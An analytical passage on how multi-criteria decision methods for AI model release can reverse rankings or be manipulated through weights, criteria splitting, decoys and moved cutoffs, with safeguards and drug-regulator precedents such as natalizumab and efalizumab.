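Full release beats open-weight release on misuse and evidence and ties with it on the other criteria, so the preference indices are 0.40 for full release and 0 for open-weight release. Limited release beats open-weight release on three criteria but loses on benefit, with indices of 0.55 and 0.45 respectively. Adding open-weight release therefore contributes a net 0.40 to full release and 0.10 to limited release. After averaging over three opponents, full release has a net flow of +0.13 and limited release has +0.10. Full release ranks first because it beats open-weight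 release, an option nobody should choose, by a larger margin than limited release does.

A preference function that accounts for the size of each lead can prevent this. With the linear function and a threshold of 100 points, limited release stays ahead, 0.14 to 0.11. With a threshold of 50 points, full release wins again, so the analyst has to check whether the chosen threshold prevents the reversal.

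ELECTRE I is more stable in one respect. Adding or removing a third option can't change whether limited release outranks full release, as long as the weights and veto thresholds stay the same. Adding open-weight release leaves the recommendation unchanged because the other three options all outrank it.

Yet the kernel, the set that ELECTRE I recommends, does depend on the whole list of options. Suppose the developer also considers letting vetted organisations run the model inside their own secure networks. This plan scores 45 for benefit, 75 for safety from misuse, 55 for safety from misaligned behaviour and 40 for evidence, since the developer sees less of what happens. With the earlier cutoff of 0.55 and the same vetoes, it outranks both limited release and hold. It doesn't outrank full release, which is better on benefit and evidence, and the vetoes stop full release from outranking it.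 Limited release therefore leaves the kernel. Full release enters the kernel even though limited release still outranks it, because no option left in the kernel does.

ELECTRE's ranking versions have a similar weakness. Wang and Triantaphyllou reported in 2008 that ELECTRE methods can fail a common test, which replaces a losing option with an even worse one and checks whether the winner changes. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) also credits them with showing that changes to the options or thresholds can create cycles in outranking methods.

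Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests why a better formula alone won't eliminate rank reversal. If criteria are treated as voters, a method that uses only the order of the options on each criterion can't both satisfy independence and always produce a complete, consistent ranking, unless a single criterion determines the result or the method ignores unanimous preferences. PROMETHEE with the usual preference function always produces a ranking but violates independence. ELECTRE I's pairwise comparisons satisfy independence but may not form a ranking. A weighted sum on fixed scales can do both because it also uses the size of each gap, but the developer has to supply the exchange rates between criteria that Roy wanted to avoid.

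Sorting avoids the conflict because it compares each option only with a fixed standard. Under the earlier reference profile of 30, 50, 40 and 40, open-weight release is unacceptable, and the other three options stay in the same classes. People can still undermine this by revising the standard after seeing the list of options. Full release may look moderate next to open-weight release, and executives may be tempted to lower the misuse standard until full release passes.

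### How much the choice of method matters

Methods can also disagree when the list of options stays the same. *MCDA4AI* (Olabanjo and Honenberger, 2026) compares five methods in a simulation where a hospital must choose among ten AI models for medical diagnosis. The models differ in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. The paper ranks them with the weighted sum, AHP, TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE under four sets of weights for different circumstances, then varies the weights further.

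Running each method with several sets of weights is a good design because it can show whether the method or the weights affect the result more. The table below does this for the release example, showing the top option under each method as the benefit weight changes and the other weights stay in their original proportions. AHP uses column shares here, and PROMETHEE uses the usual preference function.

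| Benefit weight | Weighted sum | AHP | VIKOR | PROMETHEE II | TOPSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 0.30 | Limited | Limited | Limited | Hold | Limited |
| 0.45 | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Full |
| 0.60 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

The weights matter more than the method in this example. The top option changes under all five methods as the weight on benefit increases, and the methods disagree only in the two middle rows, where limited release has a smaller lead over one of the other options. The developer can treat disagreement about the top option as a warning that the decision is close.

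Agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The weighted sum and AHP both multiply scores by weights and add the results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. All five methods also use the same scores, so if the testers have underestimated the danger of misuse, every method will make full release look better than it is.

Adding open-weight release makes the methods disagree more. If the analyst rescales the misuse column and keeps the old weights, VIKOR ranks full release first, although it still proposes limited release alongside it as a compromise. TOPSIS keeps full release first and ranks open-weight release second, with a closeness of 0.56 against 0.55 for limited release. TOPSIS therefore ranks the most dangerous plan above one that is better on three of the four criteria, which is a strong reason not to use it for release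 decisions. This happens because TOPSIS gives higher scores to plans farther from the anti-ideal point, and open-weight release is far from that point on usefulness.

A ranking can also change with the numbers assigned to verbal judgments. Mazurek and Calvo examined a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station near the Moon, saying only which feature in each pair was more important or that the two were equal. NASA entered 2 for "more important" and calculated the ranking with AHP. Mazurek and Calvo tried larger numbers for the first six features. Removing rubbish ranked above having a table in the common room when the number was 2 or 3, but below it from 4 upwards.

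They proved that this can't happen if the analyst calculates weights from the geometric mean of each row, as Buckley's fuzzy method does, instead of the eigenvector. Raising every comparison to some power then raises every weight to the same power, which leaves their order unchanged. The example is less alarming because the astronauts' answers contain conflicts that larger numbers magnify. The consistency ratio is 0.08 when "more important" means 2 but exceeds 0.3 when it means 4, so an analyst following Saaty's rule of thumb would have rejected the table before the order changed. Still, the geometric mean removes the risk and is just as easy to calculate.

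### Unstable model leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank AI models have the same problems. Some rank models by average win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged across benchmarks. Suppose model A beats model B on three benchmarks out of five, so A leads by 60% to 40%. B's developer then submits model C, a slightly weaker version of B. The order is A, B, C on the three benchmarks where A is best, and B, C, A on the other two. A's win rate stays at 60%, but B's rises to 70% because B beats C on every benchmark. B is now first, although A still beats it on most benchmarks. This can happen unintentionally, since companies often release several sizes of one model at once.

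Other leaderboards ask people to vote between two models' answers and then calculate one rating per model. Suppose each pair of models receives 100 votes, and A wins 55 against B and 60 against C, while B wins 80 against C. The usual statistical model for such ratings puts B first, because B has won 125 votes and A only 115. Without C, A ranks first because it won 55 of the 100 votes against B. A leaderboard that averages scores on a fixed scale does not have this problem, although its ranking still depends on which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them.

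Recommendations for particular tasks vary even more. *HugSelect* is a tool that uses a weighted sum to recommend models from Hugging Face, a large public repository. Its developers tested it on 44 published projects by checking whether a list of ten recommendations included the model each project had used. HugSelect's list did in 61% of cases, Claude's in 64% and ChatGPT's in 52%. Yet only about 12% of the models that either chatbot recommended were also on HugSelect's list. Since a project's own choice wasn't necessarily the best one, the low overlap may mean that many models were suitable. But it does show that a model's place in one top ten is a poor predictor of its place in another.

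Removing the quality criteria that HugSelect draws from users' comments lowered its success rate from 61% to 41%.

If a developer scored a model's benefit by its leaderboard position, the release decision would be subject to this instability. A rival's launch could lower the score even if the model was as useful to its users as before. The developer would do better to use the underlying results, such as the share of tasks the model completes, and subtract what rivals offer in a separate step.

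## Manipulation of weights and criteria

Someone who wants a particular answer from a multi-criteria analysis can often get it while following every step of the method. The weights, scales, list of options and pass marks all depend on judgement, and a person who can see how each choice affects the result can make the choices that favour the answer they want. For example, an executive who favours full release may be able to make it the top-ranked option without changing any test results.

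### Searching for convenient weights

Suppose the executives agree that the weights in the release example are rough, and that any weight within 0.10 of the original is reasonable. An analyst who favours an option f can then search for the weights that put f furthest ahead:

maximise t, subject to V(f) − V(a) ≥ t for every other option a

The weights must also stay within their permitted ranges and add up to 1. Because the scores are fixed, every condition is linear in the weights, so the search is a linear programme that ordinary spreadsheet software can solve.

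| Favoured option | Benefit | Misuse | Misaligned behaviour | Evidence | Full release | Limited release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 65 | 59 | 25 |
| Limited release | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| Hold | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 35 | 57 | 65 |

The last three columns give the totals. Each option can win under some set of weights, and few of the weights look odd. Even the zero weight for evidence is defensible, since that column overlaps with the safety scores. If the weights have to stay within 0.05 of the originals, limited release always wins. Agreeing only on the order of the criteria would still let the analyst change the winner, because full release wins if benefit gets nearly all the weight, and hold wins if benefit and the two safety criteria get about a third each.

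Dong, Liu and colleagues studied the same problem for longer lists in *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making* (2018). They define an option's ranking range as the best and worst places it can get under any permitted weights. To find the best place, they give each rival a variable that is 1 if the rival ranks above the favoured option and 0 otherwise, then look for the weights that minimise the sum of these variables.

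They applied this to 50 universities that an international league table scores on six criteria, such as prizes won by staff and papers in leading journals. With no limits on the weights, one university could rank anywhere from 1st to 47th. Another, which ranked second under equal weights, could fall to 25th. The top university could only be first or second, because it scored well on nearly every criterion. The widest ranges depend on weights that no committee would accept, such as putting all the weight on one criterion.

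A manipulator who expects questions will want to change the weights as little as possible. Dong and colleagues therefore also search for the weights closest to the original ones that produce the desired ranking. They found weights that would lift a university from seventh to second, but no weights would move a group of four from 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th to 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th. Release decisions are easier to manipulate, because the manipulator usually cares only about which option comes first. In the release example, moving just over 0.06 of the weight from misuse to benefit puts full release ahead.

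The Analytic Hierarchy Process can be manipulated in the same way. *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives* (2023) proposes an algorithm that finds the table of pairwise comparisons closest to the original in which two chosen options tie. The distance between the two tables measures how hard the manipulation is. In the earlier AHP table for the release criteria, changing one answer is enough. If the executives say that benefit counts four times as much as misuse, instead of twice as much, full release beats limited release by 58 to 55. The consistency ratio rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, but the table still passes the usual consistency check because the ratio is below Saaty's limit of 0.10.

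### Limits on the weights

Most groups would not let one person choose the weights freely. *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) considers a group whose members each state a range for every weight. The final weights are the average of the members' weights. The manipulator can use any value inside a member's range without spending any resources, but needs money, time or persuasion to move a member outside it, and needs more the further the member has to move.

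The idea is easy to apply to the benefit weight. If the other weights keep their original proportions, full release wins when the benefit weight is above about 0.51. Suppose three executives accept benefit weights of 0.40–0.45, 0.40–0.50 and 0.45–0.55. The highest average within these ranges is 0.50, so the manipulator has to persuade one executive to go about 0.045 beyond their limit, and will approach whoever is easiest to persuade. If the third executive had accepted anything up to 0.60, the manipulator would not have needed anyone to exceed their limit. Accepting a wide range may feel modest, but it also lets the manipulator shift the average further without exceeding anyone's limit.

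Dong and colleagues favour a different defence, the ordered weighted average. Its weights apply to an option's highest score, its second-highest and so on, whichever criteria those scores come from, so a manipulator can't put extra weight on the criterion where the favoured option is strong. With this method, the university that could otherwise rank anywhere from 1st to 47th could rank only from 1st to 10th. The ranges of possible ranks were also much narrower on average in randomly generated tables.

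In the release example, this rule would stop full release from ever beating limited release. Full release's scores, in descending order, are 100, 50, 0 and 0, while limited release's are 100, 70, 60 and 40. But the rule's drawbacks outweigh this protection. It would rate a useful, dangerous release the same as a safe, useless one with the same four scores, and the executives could no longer give preventing misuse more weight than collecting evidence.

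### Splitting a criterion

Changing the list of criteria can have the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose the executives, wanting to be neutral, weight every criterion equally. An analyst then proposes replacing "benefit to users" with more detailed criteria, such as benefits to medicine, science, education and business. Each option scores the same on each new criterion as it did on overall benefit.

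| Number of benefit criteria | Total weight on benefit | Full release | Limited release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 50.0 | 62.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 64.3 | 55.7 | 28.6 |

Full release goes from last place to first, although the analyst has added no information about any option. An opponent of release could instead split misuse into biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda. The hold option would then score 71.4 and limited release 68.6. Either split would look like a request for more careful analysis.

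People tend to give a criterion more total weight when it is split into parts, even though the parts should share its original weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight hierarchies with three objectives, spelled out as three, four, five or six criteria. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's judgements of whole options. They attributed the effect to a consideration coming to mind more easily when its parts are written out.

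Warning people about this splitting bias may not be enough to prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training reduced the bias in a real dispute over regulating a Finnish lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of criteria in it. A master's thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, *Structuring Effects in Environmental Decision Models*, adds that the bias was equally large for environmental and economic criteria, which is evidence that the residents were not only expressing a love of the lake. These results are discouraging for public consultation, because the residents had the most at stake and were easier to steer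 than the students.

The effect on any one person is less predictable. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, criticised earlier researchers for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In her data, an objective with four parts had an average weight of 0.47 when people weighted it as a whole and 0.64 when they weighted its parts. But one participant included in those averages gave it almost the same weight both ways, 0.77 and 0.79, and for some people splitting the objective lowered its weight. She traced the bias to people's habit of choosing numbers that show only the order of the criteria. A manipulator therefore can't rely on splitting to change a particular chief executive's weights in the intended direction, but is more likely to succeed with the average of a large group.

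Splitting a criterion can change which option wins even when the weights are only partly biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* starts from the conjecture that people begin with equal weights and then adjust them too little. Suppose the executives' true weights are the original 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, but they adjust only halfway from equal weights to these. With four criteria, limited release beats full release by 63 to 44. With benefit split into four criteria, full release wins by 57.1 to 56.9.

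A natural remedy is to weight the main groups first and then divide each group's weight among its criteria, but this can cause the opposite problem. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 real environmental and energy analyses, nearly all of which weighted criteria group by group. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights they compared, criteria in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. People seem reluctant to give any main group a very high or very low weight, so each criterion in a large group tends to get less.

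Whoever designs the hierarchy can exploit either bias. If executives will weight all the criteria at once, a supporter of release can favor it by splitting benefit into many parts. If they will weight the groups first, the supporter can keep benefit separate and put every safety test in one group. Marttunen and colleagues report that some analysts hide the criteria within each group until people have weighted the main groups. This stops the number of criteria from influencing people directly, but they may then be unsure what a heading such as "safety" includes.

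### End points, decoys and moved cutoffs

An analyst can also manipulate the result by stretching a scale while keeping the weights fixed. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns about this. In the release example, the analyst could argue that the misuse scale should start at something worse than full release, such as release with no safeguards. If this lengthens the scale by at least 62% and the misuse weight stays at 0.30, full release ranks first.

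The executives should raise the weight to match, but von Nitzsch and Weber found that people tend to adjust too little. Some hardly seem to consider the range at all. Marttunen and colleagues mention a wind farm study in which one stakeholder weighted a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times as heavily as a €117 million difference in investment costs.

A decoy is an option added to help another option win. The open-weight plan discussed earlier acts as a decoy if the analyst rescales the misuse scores but keeps the old weights. Decoys can also influence people before anyone calculates a total. Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2016) found in *Differences Attract* that people chose less consistently when added options widened the largest difference on some attribute. An extreme proposal might therefore change how executives weight misuse, even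 if they reject the proposal at once.

Leaving an option out is simpler. If nobody proposes limited release, full release beats hold by 50 to 45. A missing option is also harder to notice than a strange one, and a manager can explain the omission by saying there was no time to design an access programme for vetted users.

In sorting methods, the cutoff is the obvious thing to manipulate. Under the developer's ELECTRE TRI rule, full release only just triggers the misuse veto. If someone lowers the misuse standard from 50 to 49 after seeing the result, full release passes, and a one-point change on a rough scale looks like a technical correction. A team could also leave the standard alone, repeat the test, and report only a run that the model passed. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent runs.

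The analyst may also choose the method after seeing the results. The weighted sum leads to limited release, TOPSIS leads to full release, and ELECTRE I with a cutoff of 0.60 leaves the default in place.

### Manipulation, bias and honest revision

Dong and colleagues assume a dishonest decision-maker who works backwards from a desired ranking, but much of the danger probably comes from people who believe what they say. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch may sincerely come to think that the benefits deserve more weight, and a safety researcher who has spent a year studying one risk may overrate it. The numbers that result from such motivated judgement can look exactly like deliberate manipulation. Weights can also be distorted without dishonesty or a motive, as they were among the residents in the Finnish experiment.

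Some changes should be allowed after the first calculation. Swing weighting itself gives people a chance to reconsider their answers, and Pöyhönen recommends that an analyst also check for inconsistencies throughout and ask people to explain them. People can use these opportunities to correct mistakes, but also to get the result they want.

A revision is easiest to justify when it responds to new evidence. If testers discover a jailbreak after the first calculation, the misuse score should change. The weights should normally stay the same, because the discovery does not affect how much preventing a given amount of misuse is worth. A revision is harder to judge when an executive sees that limited release ranks first and then says she forgot about hospitals when she weighted benefit. She may be right, because if hospitals would gain from full release and she left them out, her weight for that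 swing was too low.

The executive looked for a mistake only because she disliked the result. If full release had won, she might never have thought of hospitals, or of the harms she had also forgotten. If a company reopens only the analyses with unwelcome answers, its decisions will lean towards what it wanted, even when each correction is justified. The company could address this without having to prove what the executive was thinking. A fair rule would require the same search for forgotten harms as for forgotten benefits, and would have people write down the reason for a change before anyone recalculates the totals. It would also apply the new weight to the next model, where it may be less convenient.

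### Fixing the analysis in advance

If a developer fixes its weights before the results arrive, nobody can use the linear programme above to search for weights that suit those results. The analyst can still lengthen a scale, add a decoy or switch to TOPSIS, so the developer also has to fix the criteria, end points, cutoffs, method and number of test runs in advance. The end points have to be fixed before the weights, which rules out local scales.

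Advance commitment also works less well if people can guess the scores. A new model often resembles its predecessor, so an executive who knows how the last one scored can choose weights that favour the new one. Using the same rules for several models in a row makes this harder, since weights that favour one release may count against a later one. However, a company can still choose lenient rules at the start, or relax them under pressure if its policy allows it, as some developers' policies do.

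### Publishing sensitivity ranges

A developer can instead publish how far the weights can move before the decision changes, which stops it from presenting a narrow win as a clear one. However, analysts often vary one input at a time, which can be misleading. When the benefit weight changes and the other weights keep their proportions, the hold option wins if the benefit weight is below about 0.19. In the table of convenient weights, the hold option wins at a benefit weight of 0.35 because the proportions of the other weights have also changed.

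Small changes of different kinds can also add up. Suppose an analyst makes three adjustments:

- full release's evidence score rises from 50 to 75
- the misuse scale becomes 20% longer at the dangerous end
- the benefit weight rises from 0.45 to 0.47, with the others in proportion

Any one of these changes alone leaves limited release at least 4.5 points ahead of full release, but together they put full release ahead by 0.3 points. Testing each change separately would therefore make the result look stable.

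The developer would do better to publish the range of ranks each option can get when all the weights vary at once. In the release example, limited release always ranks first if the weights can change by up to 0.05, but any of the three options can rank first if they can change by up to 0.10. The developer would have to justify how much variation it allowed, or show the results for several amounts. The ranges would still cover only the options and criteria in the table.

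### Independent panels and outside reviewers

Having several panels set weights separately makes it harder for one person to control the result, provided the developer combines their answers sensibly. Suppose two panels give benefit a weight of 0.45 and a third, hoping for full release, gives it 0.70. Full release wins if the developer uses the average, 0.53, but limited release wins with the median, 0.45, which a manipulator could raise only by winning over a second panel.

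Using several panels offers little protection against a bias they share. If all three panels receive a hierarchy that splits benefit into four sub-criteria, they may all overweight benefit, and their agreement will seem to confirm the weights. The developer could instead give each panel a different version of the hierarchy, so that a large gap between their weights would reveal the splitting effect.

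Whoever chooses the panel members can also influence the weights. In the analyses that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed, environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. One possible reason they give is that few participants would have had to pay for the projects. Three panels of a developer's employees would be independent of one another but not of the company. Panels of outsiders would have other interests, so the developer should publish each panel's members and weights as well as the median.

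Outside reviewers can check things that panels never see. They can delete each losing option, merge the split criteria, restore the original end points and run the search for convenient weights themselves. They can also calculate the smallest change in the pairwise comparisons that would have reversed the result. A small change doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since honest decisions can be close, but it helps reviewers decide which comparisons to ask about.

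To detect manipulation, reviewers need the earlier versions of the analysis as well as the final one. A misuse standard of 49 looks ordinary in a finished table to someone who doesn't know that it was 50 the week before. Reviewers also can't recalculate the score of a test that nobody ran, and they may hesitate to ask for one if the developer chooses and pays them. A dated record of every change, which staff can't edit afterwards, would help reviewers notice that a standard has moved. To find a missing test, a reviewer needs access to the model and enough time to run the test.

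## How drug regulators have used multi-criteria analysis

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must submit its trial results to an outside regulator, which can refuse approval. The regulator has to weigh benefits and harms measured in different units, such as relapses avoided and cases of liver damage, using trials that can miss rare harms. In the main trial of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, 627 patients took it. Doctors later found that about 1.5 patients in 1,000 developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that causes severe disability or death. At that rate, a trial of 627 patients has a 39% chance of showing no cases. AI developers face the same difficulty when they test for rare harms, so drug approval is probably the closest precedent for their release decisions.

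### Five workshops in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises the European Commission on which medicines to approve. When it began looking for a more consistent way to weigh benefits against risks, its researchers interviewed 55 staff at six agencies, who disagreed about what "benefit" and especially "risk" meant. The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011) describes a later stage, in which agencies in France, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain each chose a drug then under review. At each agency, four to six assessors and experts spent a day with a facilitator building a weighted sum, and set the weights themselves by swing weighting.

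The workshops ran alongside the official reviews without affecting them. Because the drugs were confidential, the report does not compare the models with the official decisions. It illustrates the method with a hypothetical arthritis treatment, Drug X, which scores 55 at the lower dose and 50 at the higher one, against 44 for a placebo. The unfavourable effects have 43% of the total weight, and the placebo would rank first only if that share rose above about 74%.

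The result looks robust, but one of the weights is hard to defend. The assessors judged that cutting deaths from 3% to zero was worth about as much as raising the share of patients with a 70% improvement from zero to 100%. Those patients also count toward the scores for two lower levels of improvement. If the scale for deaths is linear, the weights imply that 16 such patients make up for one death. The assessors found the comparison difficult and might have answered differently if someone had put it to them as 16 patients for one death.

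One group added a criterion for serious side effects that nobody had yet observed. When the group set that criterion's weight to zero, the higher dose scored substantially better relative to the placebo. An AI developer would similarly have to choose how much weight to give loss of control.

Nineteen participants rated the usual process before the workshop and the modelling afterwards. They rated the modelling an average of 1.12 points higher on a seven-point scale, and 2.95 points higher for how easily they could test different perspectives. This is weak evidence that the method improves decisions, because the ratings measure only participants' opinions at the end of the workshop, and the agencies had picked drugs they considered suitable.

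The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) recommended a simpler approach for general use, based mainly on the Effects Table. This is a performance table that gives a definition and unit for each effect, with a final column for remaining uncertainties. It has no weights or total. The report described full MCDA as most useful for difficult or contentious cases, where the benefit-risk balance could tip either way.

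### Natalizumab in full

PROTECT, a public-private research consortium coordinated by the EMA, tested methods on medicines that regulators had already ruled on. It shortlisted 13 approaches. Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) applied several of them to natalizumab in *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report*.

The weights came from two representatives of the European Multiple Sclerosis Platform, an association of patient groups. Asking patients directly would have required ethics approval in every country involved. The researchers wanted the representatives to judge as a regulator acting for patients would, but the two felt they couldn't and gave their own values. They completed questionnaires separately and then agreed on joint answers.

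The simplest calculation multiplies each event's weight by the change in the share of patients who experience it. The table compares natalizumab with a placebo over two years, using the PML rate known after approval.

| Event | Weight | Change per 1,000 patients | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | 3.9 | 260 fewer | +1.014 |
| Worsening disability | 5.6 | 120 fewer | +0.672 |
| PML | 55.9 | 1.5 more | −0.084 |
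| Raised liver enzymes | 11.2 | 10 more | −0.112 |
| Serious herpes infection | 6.7 | 10 more | −0.067 |
| Seizure | 5.6 | No change | 0 |
| Infusion or injection reaction | 2.8 | 56 more | −0.157 |
| Hypersensitivity | 1.1 | 50 more | −0.055 |
| Flu-like reaction | 1.1 | No change | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.211** |

The weights add up to slightly less than 100 because the calculation omits convenience and birth defects. The total is equivalent to preventing worse disability in about 216 out of 1,000 patients.

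PML has more than half the weight but hardly affects the result. Each weight is for a change from every patient having the event to none having it, so weights of 55.9 for PML and 5.6 for worsening disability mean that one case of PML counts as much as ten cases of worsening disability. Natalizumab prevents 80 cases of worsening disability for each case of PML it causes. With the other figures unchanged, the total would fall to zero only if PML were about 15 times as common, or if one case of PML counted as much as 154 cases of worsening disability.

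Some of the other weights are odd. Infusion and injection reactions subtract nearly twice as much from the total as PML does, and two such reactions count as much as one case of worsening disability. The representatives never compared these reactions directly with worsening disability. They compared each with PML, and people have trouble judging how far apart two things are when both are small next to a third. In the comparison with interferon beta, an older drug, avoiding flu-like reactions adds 0.231 to natalizumab's lead, while preventing disability adds only 0.168.

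Giving these minor reactions less weight would increase natalizumab's lead over the placebo, so it would not change that conclusion. A weight for PML that was far too low would be a more serious problem. Nixon and colleagues thought this possible, because people tend to underrate harms they have never experienced. They also noted that people who weigh everything at once in their heads have the opposite bias, because they overestimate how likely rare events are.

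The European regulators' decisions matched the model's result. They approved natalizumab in 2006 and, after 31 confirmed cases of PML worldwide, kept it on the market in 2010 with stronger warnings. However, they approved it only for patients with highly active disease, whereas most trial patients had not tried another treatment. The model supports giving natalizumab rather than a placebo to the patients in the trials, but it gives little guidance on which patients should have it in practice.

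### Efalizumab and the weight that decided it

In another PROTECT case, the model's result differed from the regulators' decision. *Supplement 2 to Wave 1 Case Study Report 1:b:iii* (Phillips and Zafiropoulos, 2013) describes a one-day meeting to assess efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, from the viewpoint of a regulator in early 2009. Efalizumab scored 51 and the placebo 31, but regulators had suspended the drug in February 2009 because they judged that its harms, including PML, outweighed its benefits.

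The 20-point lead depends on one comparison. The group gave twice as much weight to an increase from zero to 60% in the share of patients with a 75% improvement as to a drop from five to zero in the number of PML cases. If the two changes had equal weight, the drug and the placebo would roughly tie, and any more weight on PML would put the placebo ahead. According to PROTECT's *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA-Deterministic)*, the group settled on 2 to 1 after considerable debate, and not everyone agreed.

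Two of the participants worked for Merck Serono, which had marketed the drug, and one of them had been responsible for its safety when regulators suspended it. This doesn't show that anyone manipulated the weights, but a different group could easily have chosen weights of 1 to 1 and agreed with the regulators.

The PML scale was also poor because it counted cases, while the scales for benefits used percentages of patients. Three cases would get the same score whether 5,000 or 50,000 people had taken the drug, although the risk to each patient would differ tenfold. An AI developer would make the same mistake by scoring a model on its number of reported incidents without accounting for how many people used it.

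Regulators and the company had discussed limiting treatment to two years in 2009, but the group could not assess this option because there were no data on it. Phillips and Zafiropoulos also could not tell from the public documents which effects the regulators had considered relevant, so it is impossible to tell whether the regulators weighted PML more heavily than the group did or were looking at different evidence.

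PROTECT's other studies took weights from other people. PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* reports that physicians and regulators on the study team rated the importance of each effect of rimonabant, a weight-loss drug, from 0 to 10. Earlier experiments showed that people giving such ratings largely ignore the range of each scale. PROTECT later obtained weights from patients in London with multiple sclerosis, using swing weighting, AHP and two other methods.

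### Antidepressants without fixed weights

Some researchers avoided choosing weights. *A stochastic multicriteria model for evidence-based decision making in drug benefit-risk analysis* (Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues, 2011) used stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which works out the weights that would favour each option. It compared the antidepressants fluoxetine and venlafaxine with a placebo on the share of patients who responded to treatment and the rates of three common side effects. There were clear trade-offs among the three options, so the best choice depends on how much a person values a response compared with avoiding side effects.

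An invented example shows why this can be enough for a regulator. Suppose an antidepressant helps 15 more patients in 100 than a placebo does, but gives 20 more patients nausea. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks that being helped is worth at least 1.33 times as much as avoiding nausea. Many patients with severe depression would agree, and some with mild depression might not. The regulator can approve the drug and let doctors and patients apply their own weights.

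*Multicriteria benefit-risk assessment using network meta-analysis* (van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and colleagues, 2012) extended the approach to four antidepressants and a placebo, combining evidence from a network of trials. The results were so uncertain that it was difficult to choose between the four drugs. This matters less for approval than for prescribing, since a regulator can approve all four. The paper also suggested that an analysis without preferences can be useful for presenting trial results on several outcomes.

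### Why the FDA declined to use a formula

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose a structured, qualitative framework. Its reviewers describe the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each topic, they set out the evidence and uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. The FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making* gives the aims as clarity, transparency and consistency, and adds that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the agency to consider how to use information about patients' experience.

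Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math* reported in 2019 that a group of large drug companies had pressed the FDA for more than a decade to adopt a quantitative formula. The agency made changes in response but kept its basic approach. Durivage (2022) described the assessment in the draft guidance that followed as qualitative and dependent on subjective judgement. One reason for this approach is that the evidence is always incomplete when the agency decides. For example, the FDA cites uncertainty about how often rare serious side effects occur and whether a drug keeps working in long-term use. A formula needs a number for each, and the total can look more certain than those numbers are.

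The European cases support the FDA's caution. Natalizumab's weights made two injection reactions equal to one case of worsening disability, which a reader could not tell from the total of 1.211 alone. Efalizumab's result depended on a ratio that the group itself disputed. A published formula would also show companies which effects earn the most points, so they could design trials to suit it.

In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology argued that judgement need not always be qualitative. It asked the FDA to replace "inevitably" with "often" and pointed out that the agency had recently used structured, quantitative methods itself. But it did not want the FDA to prescribe a particular method.

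A stronger argument for using numbers is that a decision made in words implies weights anyway. Natalizumab left the US market in 2005 because of PML and returned in 2006, partly because patients demanded it. Nixon and colleagues calculated that the withdrawal implied treating one case of PML as being as bad as about 60 cases of worsening disability, six times the figure the patient representatives gave. Stating both figures would have shown what the disagreement was about. Nobody could make such a comparison for efalizumab because the regulators had not recorded their reasoning in enough detail.

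Both agencies now use MCDA in a supporting role. The FDA's final guidance, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), explains how benefits, risks and ways of managing risk factor into the agency's decisions before and after approval, and does not make approval depend on a score. In Europe, public assessment reports now include the Effects Table, according to EUPATI's *Benefit-risk evaluation at the time of approval*. Companies can submit quantitative models as supporting evidence, and some were already doing so by 2011, according to an EMA report from that year.

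This division seems sensible. When the answer is obvious from the table, weights add work and little else. In a close case, the most useful result of the modelling is the exchange rate that the answer depends on, such as counting one case of PML as equal to ten cases of worsening disability, because people who have never heard of MCDA can dispute it.

### How a medicine differs from an AI model

A regulator approves a medicine for particular patients and a particular use. The natalizumab table works because all the patients in it have the same disease and the events can be counted per 1,000 patients. A single release of a general-purpose AI model reaches nurses, programmers and criminals, so a developer would need separate tables for different users and uses. Releasing a model only to vetted organisations for a stated purpose is the closest equivalent to a medical approval.

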